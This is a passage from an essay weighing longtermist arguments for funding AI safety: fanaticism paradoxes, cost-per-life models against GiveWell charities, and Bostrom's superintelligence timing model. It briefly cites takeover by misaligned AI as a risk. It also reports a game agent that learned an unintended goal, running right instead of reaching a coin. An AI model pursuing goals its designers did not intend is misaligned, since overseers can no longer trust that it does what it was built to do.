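|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade cuts the probability by 0.1% and multiplies the prize by ten, so the expected number of years rises almost tenfold. After 10,000 trades, the chance of getting the prize is about one in 22,000. In the original story, the person makes 50,000 trades with the devil in an hour and dies that night.

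Every trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks much worse than the first. A theory of how to value gambles must therefore have at least one of three properties.

- **Recklessness:** a large enough finite prize can make up for any odds, however long. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** at some point, a slight fall in the probability of a prize outweighs any finite increase in its size.
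- **Non-transitivity:** *A* can be better than *B*, and *B* better than *C*, without *A* being better than *C*.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly set the third option aside and examine the drawbacks of the other two. Suppose a timid person stops after 693 trades, when the ticket has an even chance of working. The next trade would lower that chance by 0.05 percentage points. To be sure of never reaching the bottom of the table, the person must, at some step like this, refuse the trade no matter what finite number of extra years it offers.

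The natural defence is that value has a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this even for years of one person's life, and find it less plausible still for numbers of lives. A ceiling also leads to strange choices at ordinary odds. If ten billion happy years is already close to the limit, a coin toss between ten billion happy years and an hour of misery is better than a coin toss between 10⁸⁰ happy years and an hour and one second of misery.

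Timidity also makes choices depend on things they can't affect. In the table below, *p* is a trillion times *q*, and *N* is a trillion times *n*.

| Option | Lives created with probability *p* | Lives created with probability *q* | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | *n* | 0 | 0 |
| *B* | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| *C* | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the *n* lives in the first column of every row would be in a galaxy nobody can reach, so that *A* is what happens if people here do nothing. Compared with *A*, option *C* creates a trillion times as many lives as *B*, with a trillion times the probability, so it seems obviously better. Counting the distant lives too, however, *B* gives a probability *p* + *q* of *n* lives, and *C* gives a very slightly smaller probability of vastly more. Under a timid theory, there must be some case of this kind in which *C* is no better than *B*, purely because of the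 unreachable galaxy.

Recklessness has its own problems. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. Every possible prize is finite, but a reckless player would rather play a game of this kind than keep any of them, so after winning, the player would always trade the prize for another game. Recklessness also implies that any chance of an infinite good is better than any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could have built a utopia but instead spend nearly everything they have looking for infinite value, even though they are almost certain it is impossible.

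Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that this would happen in practice. Nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is out of reach, so a consistent fanatic should constantly chase tiny differences in the probability of achieving it. On Ajeya Cotra's "train to crazy town", this stop comes after the one for astronomical but finite value. A longtermist who wants to get off between the two has to explain why it was right to stay on at the earlier stop.

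The paradox also matters for people who aren't sure which moral theory is right. If someone divides their confidence among several theories, ranks options by expected utility, and accepts any preference the theories share, their overall utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' functions. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so even slight confidence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless. Karnofsky ran into the same difficulty in 2018, when using a single metric risked committing the whole budget to the long term. The result gives some support to his separate buckets, though it doesn't determine how big they should be.

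### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In his main example, a donor has $2,000 and can either save one life for certain with bednets or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson concedes that funding it seems absurd, but he distrusts that intuition. In one experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their intuitions about a one-in-a-trillion chance aren't very reliable.

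His most surprising argument relies on uncertainty about the past. Suppose a donor rejects fanaticism and so ranks some risky option no better than a safe one, however big the risky option's prize. The world's total value includes the value of past lives, such as those in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, and uncertainty about them can reverse the donor's ranking. The safe option's small benefit raises the total above a given level only if the value of everything else falls just short of that level. If the uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, falling just short is less likely than winning the big prize.

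The risky option is then at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so it is better by stochastic dominance, a principle nearly all decision theorists accept. But the donor also knows that years of digging would remove the uncertainty and restore the original ranking, whatever turned up. The donor must therefore prefer the risky option now, despite being certain that they would stop preferring it if they learned more. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

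The strongest reply is that the principles behind such arguments can also be used to argue against fanaticism. In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) focuses first on separability, the principle that adding the same faraway events to two options never changes which is better. This principle is why the unreachable galaxy is such a problem for timid views.

Lottery *W* creates 2 lives if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Lotteries *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities as *W*, but each outcome has one life fewer (1, 3, 7 and so on). *W* is clearly better than either. By separability, *W* here and another copy of *W* in a distant galaxy must be better than *X* here and *Y* there. The outcomes of *X* and *Y* can be linked by a bonus coin. If it lands heads, *X* gives one life and *Y* gives one fewer than twice the number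 of lives *W* gives. If it lands tails, *X* and *Y* swap outcomes.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| *X*, if the bonus coin lands heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Y*, if the bonus coin lands heads | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| *X* + *Y* | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| *W* + *W* | 4 | 8 | 16 |

*X* and *Y* still have the right probabilities, but together they always give exactly as many lives as two copies of *W*. So two copies of *W* would have to be better than themselves. If only the number of happy lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance can't both be true.

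Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false, because weaker versions of the same principles, combined with stronger assumptions, still support it. He calls every remaining consistent view "very strange". In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson concedes that the simple argument from separability is unsound but maintains that a more careful one works. Nobody has yet shown that rationality requires fanaticism or rules it out. Longview, which reasons from the far future and directs money to AI safety, funded Russell's paper criticizing that reasoning.

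### Karnofsky's discount for wild estimates

These philosophers take the probabilities as given. Karnofsky questioned where such numbers come from in an August 2011 GiveWell post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He treated an estimate as a noisy measurement that a donor should combine with their existing beliefs about similar projects.

Suppose the true values of projects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An analyst estimates that one project is worth *X*, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is *s*. Bayes' rule weights each source of information by one over its variance, so the prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/*s*². The best guess is then

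(0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*s*²) ÷ (1 + 1/*s*²) = *X*/(1 + *s*²).

An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1 shrinks to 500 after adjustment, while the same estimate with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001. More extreme claims usually come with larger errors. If the error is always as large as the claim, *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(1 + *X*²), which falls as *X* rises above 1. A mugger who promises ten times as much therefore reduces the adjusted value of the offer by a factor of about ten.

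This result depends mostly on the normal prior, which makes very large values extremely unlikely. Under that prior, the probability that a project is worth 1,000 or more has over 217,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. A Cauchy distribution also has a single peak in the middle, but its tails are much fatter, and the same probability is about one in 3,000. With a Cauchy prior, an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 is adjusted to about 0.95. The adjusted value stays near 0.95 if the estimate and its error both rise to a million, so a larger promise no longer lowers it. With still fatter tails, the adjusted value grows with the promise, and the mugger's argument works again.

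The right prior is partly an empirical question. 80,000 Hours was impressed by data in which the best health treatments did 60 times as much good as the median one, and those data suggest fairly fat tails. Karnofsky's formula gives donors a good reason to distrust a rough estimate of 1,000, but it can't rule out that some projects are that good, and a sufficiently precise estimate would still persuade someone who used the formula.

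In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for possibly being mistaken about his own expected utilities when he plans for the next mugging.

### A long future requires a safe one

David Thorstad, a co-editor of *Essays on Longtermism*, has disputed how much value is at stake. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) and later papers, he argued that people who think the present is very dangerous should often think the future is worth less.

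In his simplest model, every century carries the same risk *r* of existential catastrophe, and every century that humanity survives is worth *v*. If it gets through this one, the expected number of good centuries, including this one, is

1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … = 1/*r*.

Work that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through it by *fr*. The work is therefore worth

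*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. A higher risk leaves more to prevent but shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. If the first century is worth *v*, the second 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*/*r*, where *r* is the risk per century. With a risk of 20%, that is five times the earlier figure, still far from astronomical.

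Thorstad's result depends on the risk staying high. Many longtermists believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. The next table shows the value of the same work, in multiples of *fv*, if the risk is 20% a century for a while and then drops permanently.

| Length of the dangerous period | Risk then falls to 1% a century | Risk then falls to 0.01% a century |
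|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 | 2,000 |
| 5 centuries | 9 | 820 |
| 20 centuries | 1.3 | 30 |
| Forever | 1 | 1 |

The value at stake is astronomical only if existential risk soon falls to a very low level. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) suggests that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that its wisdom might catch up. Settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids and some pandemics, but probably not against a hostile AI that could follow people there.

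The best argument that existential risk will fall is specific to AI. Takeover by misaligned AI looks like a danger confined to one transition. Once people have built very capable systems that do what they should, they may not face the same risk again every century, and those systems could help prevent other disasters. But for the risk to stay low, the safeguards would have to last more or less indefinitely, and no later invention could be comparably dangerous. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. Cotra evidently took the question seriously too, since she looked into whether a civilisation could be both vast and safe.

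A longtermist can also answer that the fall in risk only has to be reasonably likely. A donor who gives a 10% chance to the most favourable cell of the table, and otherwise expects the danger to last forever, should value the work at about 200 times *fv*. That is ordinary reasoning under uncertainty. It would be fanatical if the chance were one in a billion and the safe period correspondingly longer, because the donor would then be relying on a tiny probability that a theory of history is true.

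### Predicting what lasts

The effect of an intervention today may not last, even if civilisation does. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models this by supposing that later events can wipe out the effect. For example, a different catastrophe might destroy a civilisation that a donor had helped to save. The annual rate of such events is *k*.

If civilisation stays the same size, the expected value of the intervention is proportional to 1/*k*. If it spreads through space at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and the expected value is proportional to 1/*k*⁴. Suppose someone is 99% sure of one rate *k* and gives a 1% chance to a rate ten times lower. The lower rate then accounts for about a tenth of the expected value if civilisation stays the same size, and 99% if it expands.

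That is roughly why Tarsney's conclusions were mixed. He found that the case for longtermism looks strong for someone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on tiny probabilities, but that on some reasonable views about the facts, the case depends heavily on those probabilities.

People may not know whether an action makes the distant future better or worse, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. In 2016, Hilary Greaves distinguished simple cases from complex ones. Helping someone across the road is a simple case. It could change which children are conceived, and so create or prevent a future dictator, but nobody has a reason to expect one more than the other, so it seems fair to let these possibilities cancel. In complex cases, there are reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is a plausible example, since it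 may have made the company more careful and also helped it speed up a dangerous race.

Some philosophers think a person who can't settle on a single probability should use a range. A grantmaker might think a grant could change the chance of a good future by anything from minus one to plus three in a billion, and be unable to narrow it down. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, the grant's expected effect is anything from a loss of 10¹⁵ lives to a gain of 3 × 10¹⁵. On a common rule, one option is better than another only if it is better on every probability in the range, so this grant is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. That remains true if the future is larger, because the possible loss and the possible gain both grow. Andreas Mogensen has argued that an impartial donor may not even be required to prefer fighting malaria to granting the wishes of sick children in rich countries.

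In the latest work, researchers add that people can't list all the possibilities, let alone assign probabilities to them. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that this unawareness makes the far-future effects of our actions so indeterminate that impartial altruists have no good grounds for preferring one strategy to another. Jesse Clifton and others have explored "bracketing", or setting aside the effects one is clueless about and acting on the rest. A donor to AI safety who did this might be giving largely to protect people alive today.

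Most grantmakers would probably reply that their range isn't that wide, and that keeping people alive and in control is a better bet than most. That seems reasonable for some grants, but it relies on judgement about the next few decades, which can't be derived from the number of future lives.

### Which probability is tiny?

People in AI safety often answer the charge of fanaticism by pointing out that the risk isn't small. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misapply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. At the February 2026 summit, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%, and people would not ignore a 25% chance of dying.

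But as with a single career, fanaticism concerns the chance that the chosen option brings about the prize, not the probability of the danger. For a donor, that is the chance that a catastrophe would happen without the grant and won't happen with it. The table assumes a 10% risk from AI and uses Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur, with smaller sums preventing proportionally fewer.

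| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe if nobody spends more | 1 in 10 |
| An extra $1 billion averts it | 1 in 1,000 |
| A $1 million grant averts it | 1 in a million |
| A $100 donation averts it | 1 in 10 billion |

Raising the risk to 25% makes each of the other probabilities only two and a half times as large. The usual reply is therefore right about the danger but doesn't address the donor's odds of making a difference, which remain tiny.

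A donor can act on tiny odds without being a fanatic, however. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which is a good return on $1 million even without counting future generations.

A donor might try to avoid the problem by ignoring chances below some threshold, such as the one in 10,000 that the naturalist Buffon proposed in the 18th century. Whether a chance counts would then depend on how the spending is divided. A foundation that spends $1 billion in one decision would count its one-in-1,000 chance, but if 1,000 grantmakers spent $1 million each on the same work, each would ignore its much smaller chance. It seems better to judge the spending as a whole.

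Wilkinson makes a similar point against the argument that people live only once and so can't expect their unlikely bets to succeed. He replies that many people make such bets, and some of those bets will succeed. This is less reassuring for AI safety than for a field like medical research. A thousand medical projects have many separate chances to succeed, but a thousand AI safety grants are mostly aimed at preventing the same event. On the figures above, pooling the grants raises the chance of preventing it to one in 1,000, which leaves a 99.9% chance that the whole billion makes no difference to whether it happens.

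### From argument to conduct

In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky published *EA Is About Maximization, and Maximization Is Perilous*. He argued that maximising one thing means sacrificing anything that conflicts with it, which is dangerous unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. He didn't think effective altruists could be sure, since they disagreed about what was good and were often confused about it. He thought most of them avoided serious harm because they were moderate and decent people, even though the movement's central idea discouraged moderation.

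This warning goes further than Karnofsky's 2011 objection. A donor can correct every estimate for error and still maximise the corrected figures, and Karnofsky now doubted that people should do so wholeheartedly. Bankman-Fried, who said he would keep betting the Earth at double or nothing, soon became the obvious example of what Karnofsky feared.

Most people who accept the premises of a formal argument don't behave as Bankman-Fried said he would. Yudkowsky couldn't find the flaw in the mugger's reasoning and still wouldn't pay. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends this sort of response in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas. He argues that people can sometimes set decision theory aside without being irrational, as they have for almost all of history. If he is right, a donor's beliefs about value and probability don't by themselves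 determine what the donor is rationally committed to funding.

We also can't infer a funder's theory from a grant, since a fanatic and a worried parent could approve the same one. Beckstead's career shows how little the theory tells us about funding decisions. "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", which he wrote with Teruji Thomas, grew out of a chapter of his 2013 thesis, so he had studied the problems with recklessness before he joined Open Philanthropy and long before he ran the FTX Future Fund. He and Thomas call all three ways out of the paradox "deeply unpalatable", and their theorem is compatible with every grant he made.

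## Cost-effectiveness models with and without future generations

Leaving future generations out of a cost-effectiveness model takes only simple arithmetic. But every cost-effectiveness model of AI safety, whether or not it counts future generations, needs a figure for how much a dollar reduces risk, and nobody has measured that.

### AI safety or malaria nets?

If $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, it saves 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the same money lowers the chance by only 0.0001 points, it saves 8,000 lives at $125,000 each. The last column below uses Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. All the reductions in risk are assumptions.

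| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Cost per life, people alive today | Cost per life, 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $125 | $0.0001 |
| 0.01 points | $1,250 | $0.001 |
| 0.001 points | $12,500 | $0.01 |
| 0.0001 points | $125,000 | $0.10 |

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 with vitamin A supplements and $5,500 with malaria nets, with two other programmes in between. If only present lives count, $1 billion of AI safety work has to reduce extinction risk by between 0.002 and 0.004 percentage points to do as well. If 10¹⁶ future lives count, less than a millionth of that reduction is enough. Donors have to count future generations to prefer AI safety to nets if their estimate of the reduction falls between those thresholds, but not if it is above 0.004 points.

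Counting lives rather than years of life slightly favours AI safety, because GiveWell's programmes mostly save young children, who may have 60 years ahead of them, while the average person alive today has 40 or fewer. Counting years raises the threshold for AI safety by half or more.

The two kinds of model also rest on very different evidence. GiveWell (2024) explained how $3,000 could save a life in Nigeria. The money buys 2,189 monthly courses of malaria medicine at $1.37 each, enough to protect 498 children through the peak malaria season. Without the medicine, about 2.9 people in and around that group would die of malaria that season. Studies suggest the medicine prevents 46% of those deaths, or 1.3. GiveWell reduced this to one life because its grants lead other funders to move some of their money elsewhere. Researchers can check most of these steps against prices, surveys and trials,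 but nobody can count the extinctions a grant has prevented.

### What published models assume

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) made what he believed was the first estimate of the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction risk for people who think that creating happy people has little or no value. He assumed that 7.6 billion people would each lose 32.5 years if everyone died tomorrow, that there was a 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over the century, and that spending $1 billion every year would remove 1% of that risk. His model gave a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That compares well with extra health spending in rich countries but badly with GiveWell's charities, which save a year of a child's life for under $100.

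Lewis's central inputs, $1 billion for 330,000 years of life, imply a cost of only about $3,000 per year of life. The mean is probably higher because he let the inputs vary, and some combinations are very expensive. He considered his inputs conservative by the standards of people who work on the far future. Someone who believes the risk is ten times higher gets a cost ten times lower, but as Lewis pointed out, that person disagrees with him more about facts than about the value of future people. He took the 1% reduction from a paper about pandemics, so it is weak evidence about AI.

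*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* gives a more optimistic estimate. Counting only current lives, it puts the cost of saving one at about $375 through work on AI, $1,000 through biosecurity and $4,500 through GiveWell-style health programmes. It also estimates that about $450 spent on animal welfare does as much good as saving a human life. On these figures, AI safety is 12 times as cost-effective as health programmes but only about as cost-effective as animal welfare, so a donor would need some other reason, such as concern for future people, to put AI far ahead of both.

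Governments can justify paying much more per life than a donor looking for the cheapest way to save one. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year American programme of vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years' discounting at 7%. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if future generations are given no weight.

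Worldwide, the same programme saves 5 million lives at $80,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of an American agency, but GiveWell's charities save a life for a fifteenth to a twentieth of that, or less. So a government may be able to justify the programme without counting benefits to the far future, while a donor would fund it only because of those benefits.

Shulman and Thornley also object to the longtermist argument as a basis for policy in a democracy, because a government that accepted it would cut pensions and medical care to pay for minute reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. They see a smaller role for longtermism in persuading the public to pay for things that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

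The next table converts these models, along with Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions from 2021, to a common scale.

| Model | Cut in risk per $1 billion | Cost per life, people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (AI) | 0.03 points | $375 |
| Greaves and MacAskill (AI) | 0.001 points | $12,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley (AI, pandemics and nuclear war) | 0.00025 points | $80,000 |
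| Lewis (all extinction risks, central inputs) | 0.00013 points | about $100,000 |

The highest cost is about 270 times the lowest, and nearly all of the difference comes from the middle column. Some of the difference is justified, because a small donor can pick the best projects while a government programme includes expensive ones. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of Shulman and Thornley's programme, although it makes up more than half of the total risk in the estimates they use. If that $10 billion produced 0.04 percentage points of the programme's risk reduction, it would save lives for $5,000 each, about the same cost as GiveWell's charities.

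The evidence for the middle column is thin in every case. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard numbers. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match what we know about our own, and claim that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They have better evidence for pandemics than for AI, which has no comparable record of disasters. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and disasters of that size happen about once a century.

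The value of an extra dollar also changes as the field grows. Donors are on course to give AI safety about 3.5 times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If ten times the money does twice the good, as Karnofsky once guessed for such fields, the last dollar in 2026 does about 40% as much good as the last dollar in 2025. A cost of $1,250 per life would rise to about $3,000, close to GiveWell's range, unless progress in AI has also given researchers more useful things to do.

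### Donors who dislike long odds

These comparisons all rely on expected value. In 2023 Rethink Priorities built a model for comparing causes and studied how attitudes to risk affect the ranking. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes has an extra reason to prevent extinction, while someone who dislikes the thought of achieving nothing has a reason to avoid projects that will probably fail. Campaigns to free hens from cages did well under nearly all the attitudes to risk that Rethink Priorities considered.

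The case for AI safety depends more on counting future generations for a donor who is averse to achieving nothing than for one who simply maximises expected value. Suppose $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one-in-10,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, while the same sum spent on health programmes saves about 200,000 lives almost for certain. In expected value, AI safety saves 800,000 lives, four times as many. If the donor instead squares the probability of success before multiplying it by the number of lives, which is a fairly severe penalty, AI safety counts as only 80 lives and is 2,500 times worse than the health programmes. If 10¹⁶ future lives are included, it counts as 100 million and is again the better option.

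### If the risk estimates are far too high

A model can also go wrong by starting with too high an estimate of the risk. The blogger titotal argues that this has probably happened, and in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* cites a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. When estimates are that noisy, the top-ranked threat is likely to be one that someone has badly overestimated, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse.

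titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated an analyst who ranks 100 threats. Most of the threats have a true probability close to one in 10 million, and threats ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common. The analyst's estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. In the median run, the top threat looked about 60,000 times as likely as it was. With only ten threats on the list, the exaggeration was still about a thousandfold. Ranking also favours speculative threats over well-understood ones, because their estimates vary more.

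A correction of that size would undermine the case based on people alive today. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and $1 billion removes a hundredth of it. Saving a present life then costs $125. If the true risk is 50,000 times smaller, the cost rises to $6.25 million. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives, the cost per life is only $5 even at the lower risk. A donor who accepted the correction and kept funding AI safety would therefore be relying on the number of future lives, as account (A) supposes.

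The model's result depends on the size of the errors, which a wide spread of opinions doesn't establish. An average of many estimates can be much more accurate than a typical one if people don't all make the same mistake. Researchers have also studied AI in more detail than they would a threat picked from a list of 100. Shulman and Thornley, for example, point to AI systems that learned goals their designers didn't intend, such as one trained to reach a coin in a video game that learned to run to the right instead. titotal replies that people who study AI may have inherited an early overestimate from one another, and that no experiment directly tests the probability of extinction. titotal also concedes that nobody can validate the model.

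Another reply adapts an argument from *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, which defends large estimates of the future's value against David Thorstad's doubts. The paper argues that someone unsure of a pessimistic model should still give some weight to the alternative. By this reasoning, a person who gives titotal's correction a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the 10% estimate, should put the risk at about 1%. They would have to be nearly certain of the correction to lower the risk by a factor of 50,000. titotal could fairly answer that the 10% chance of the correction being wrong is another guess. The curse is a good reason to lower high estimates, but the simulation can't show by how much.

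The reply to Thorstad also argues that the future needn't be astronomically long to matter. If civilisation lasts only another 10,000 years, with 8 billion people in each century, 800 billion lives are still to come. Counting them lowers the $125,000 in the bottom row of the first table to $1,250, which is less than the figure for GiveWell's charities. A donor's case can therefore depend on counting future generations without assuming trillions of future people or taking a view on whether humanity will soon leave its time of perils.

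### Extinction or a recoverable disaster?

Leaving out future people also changes which disasters are most worth preventing. If Parfit's war killed 99% of people today, 80 million would survive. Killing them too would make the war about 1% worse in the view of someone who counts only the present generation, but over a million times worse in the view of someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives and expects the survivors to rebuild.

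Suppose a donor can spend $1 billion either on cutting the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points or on cutting the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 0.2 percentage points.

| What counts | Lives saved by preventing extinction | Lives saved by preventing the smaller disaster |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 800,000 | 1.6 million |
| 10¹⁶ future lives, if the population recovers quickly | 1 trillion | about 1.6 million |
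| 10¹⁶ future lives, if every later generation is a tenth smaller | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |

The case for concentrating on extinction depends on the middle row. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question whether the population would recover as that row requires. Recovery depends on how many children the survivors have, which depends on economic and social conditions. According to *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, published estimates of the value of preventing asteroid strikes, climate disasters and pandemics have relied on the long-run argument that Alexandrie and Eden examine.

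If losses are permanent, counting future generations also raises the value of malaria nets. In the bottom row, each person alive today accounts for 1.25 million future lives, because everyone has the same number of descendants on average. Saving one child for $5,000 adds 1.25 million future lives, and preventing extinction has the same relative advantage or disadvantage as when only present lives counted. Full recovery and permanent loss are both too simple as assumptions. Survivors with plenty of empty farmland might have large families, but in many countries today people have too few children to replace themselves even without a disaster. Counting future lives strengthens the case for preventing extinction over saving lives now only to the extent that populations make up their losses.

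### Speed or caution?

Counting future people makes the biggest difference to how long the world should wait before building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Bostrom argued in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of over ten million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only people alive today and finds that they should usually wait a few years at most.

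He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, they could expect another 1,400 years. A launch that has a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

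(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking such a gamble. As he notes, few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die at once.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer, but some of them die in the meantime. Let *m₀* be the annual death rate before superintelligence, *m₁* the rate afterwards and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

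(*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*).

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people who cared only about their own life expectancy would accept about a 19% chance that everyone dies. If it removes half of the remaining risk each year, they should wait until that chance falls to about 3%.

The second column of the next table gives waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. The third column uses the same formula but assumes superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. Bostrom left the perspective of future generations for later work, so the last column is a rough extension of his model. It shows how long to wait if the only aim is for humanity to survive and the annual risk of extinction from other causes is 0.01%.

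| Risk if launched today | People alive today, 1,400 years to gain | People alive today, 60 years to gain | Survival of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 38 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 51 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years | 59 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 24 years | 64 years |

At a starting risk of 20%, counting future generations lengthens the wait from eight months to half a century. If other dangers carry a 0.1% annual risk, the wait falls to 29 years. The result also depends on safety work continuing to remove a tenth of the risk for decades. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study, and then to slow. He therefore favours developing the technology quickly and pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

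For people alive today, the optimal wait before superintelligence depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. That figure is based on present death rates among the young, but nobody knows whether superintelligence would cure ageing, or how soon. If it adds only 20 years of life, the optimal wait at a 20% risk rises from eight months to 11 years. The wait also depends on people's preferences. Someone who discounts future years at 3% should wait 2.6 years, but if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they shouldn't wait at all.

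In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, but says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Another difficulty is that people alive today care about more than how long they live. Bostrom thinks concern for grandchildren, who have time to wait, may roughly cancel out concern for elderly parents, who don't. But many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and they could reasonably accept a shorter life to make that more likely, whether or not they think 10¹⁶ people are still to come.

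## What changed when the language moved from longtermism to catastrophic risk

By early 2022, some people in AI safety thought the field should make its case to the public without appealing to future generations. They argued that the danger to people alive today was reason enough to act and that talk of the distant future put listeners off. Over the next four years, the largest funder and several of its partners removed "longtermism" from their programme names. If they had also abandoned longtermism itself, and it had been determining their grants, the grants should have changed too.

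### The case for a shorter argument

In February 2022, soon after joining Anthropic, Neel Nanda wrote *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He based the case for working on existential risk on forecasts that AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that biological threats had at least a 0.1% chance. He thought either forecast would justify most of what effective altruism asked of its recruits. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, and he cared more about people alive today than about distant generations. But he thought these views made almost no difference to what he should do. Because both forecasts already strike most people as strange, he didn't want to ask them to accept a disputed moral theory as well.

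Nanda's thresholds can be roughly checked against Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. At his 1% risk from AI, the money would save present lives for about $1,250 each, less than GiveWell's recommended charities spend per life saved. At his 0.1% risk from biology, the cost rises to $12,500, which is more than those charities spend. The AI threshold therefore justifies the spending even if future generations are ignored. The biological threshold does so only if projects achieve more per dollar than Greaves and MacAskill guessed, or if preventing pandemics that fall short of extinction also counts. Nanda did count these pandemics, since he cared less than longtermists do about whether humanity could recover from a collapse.

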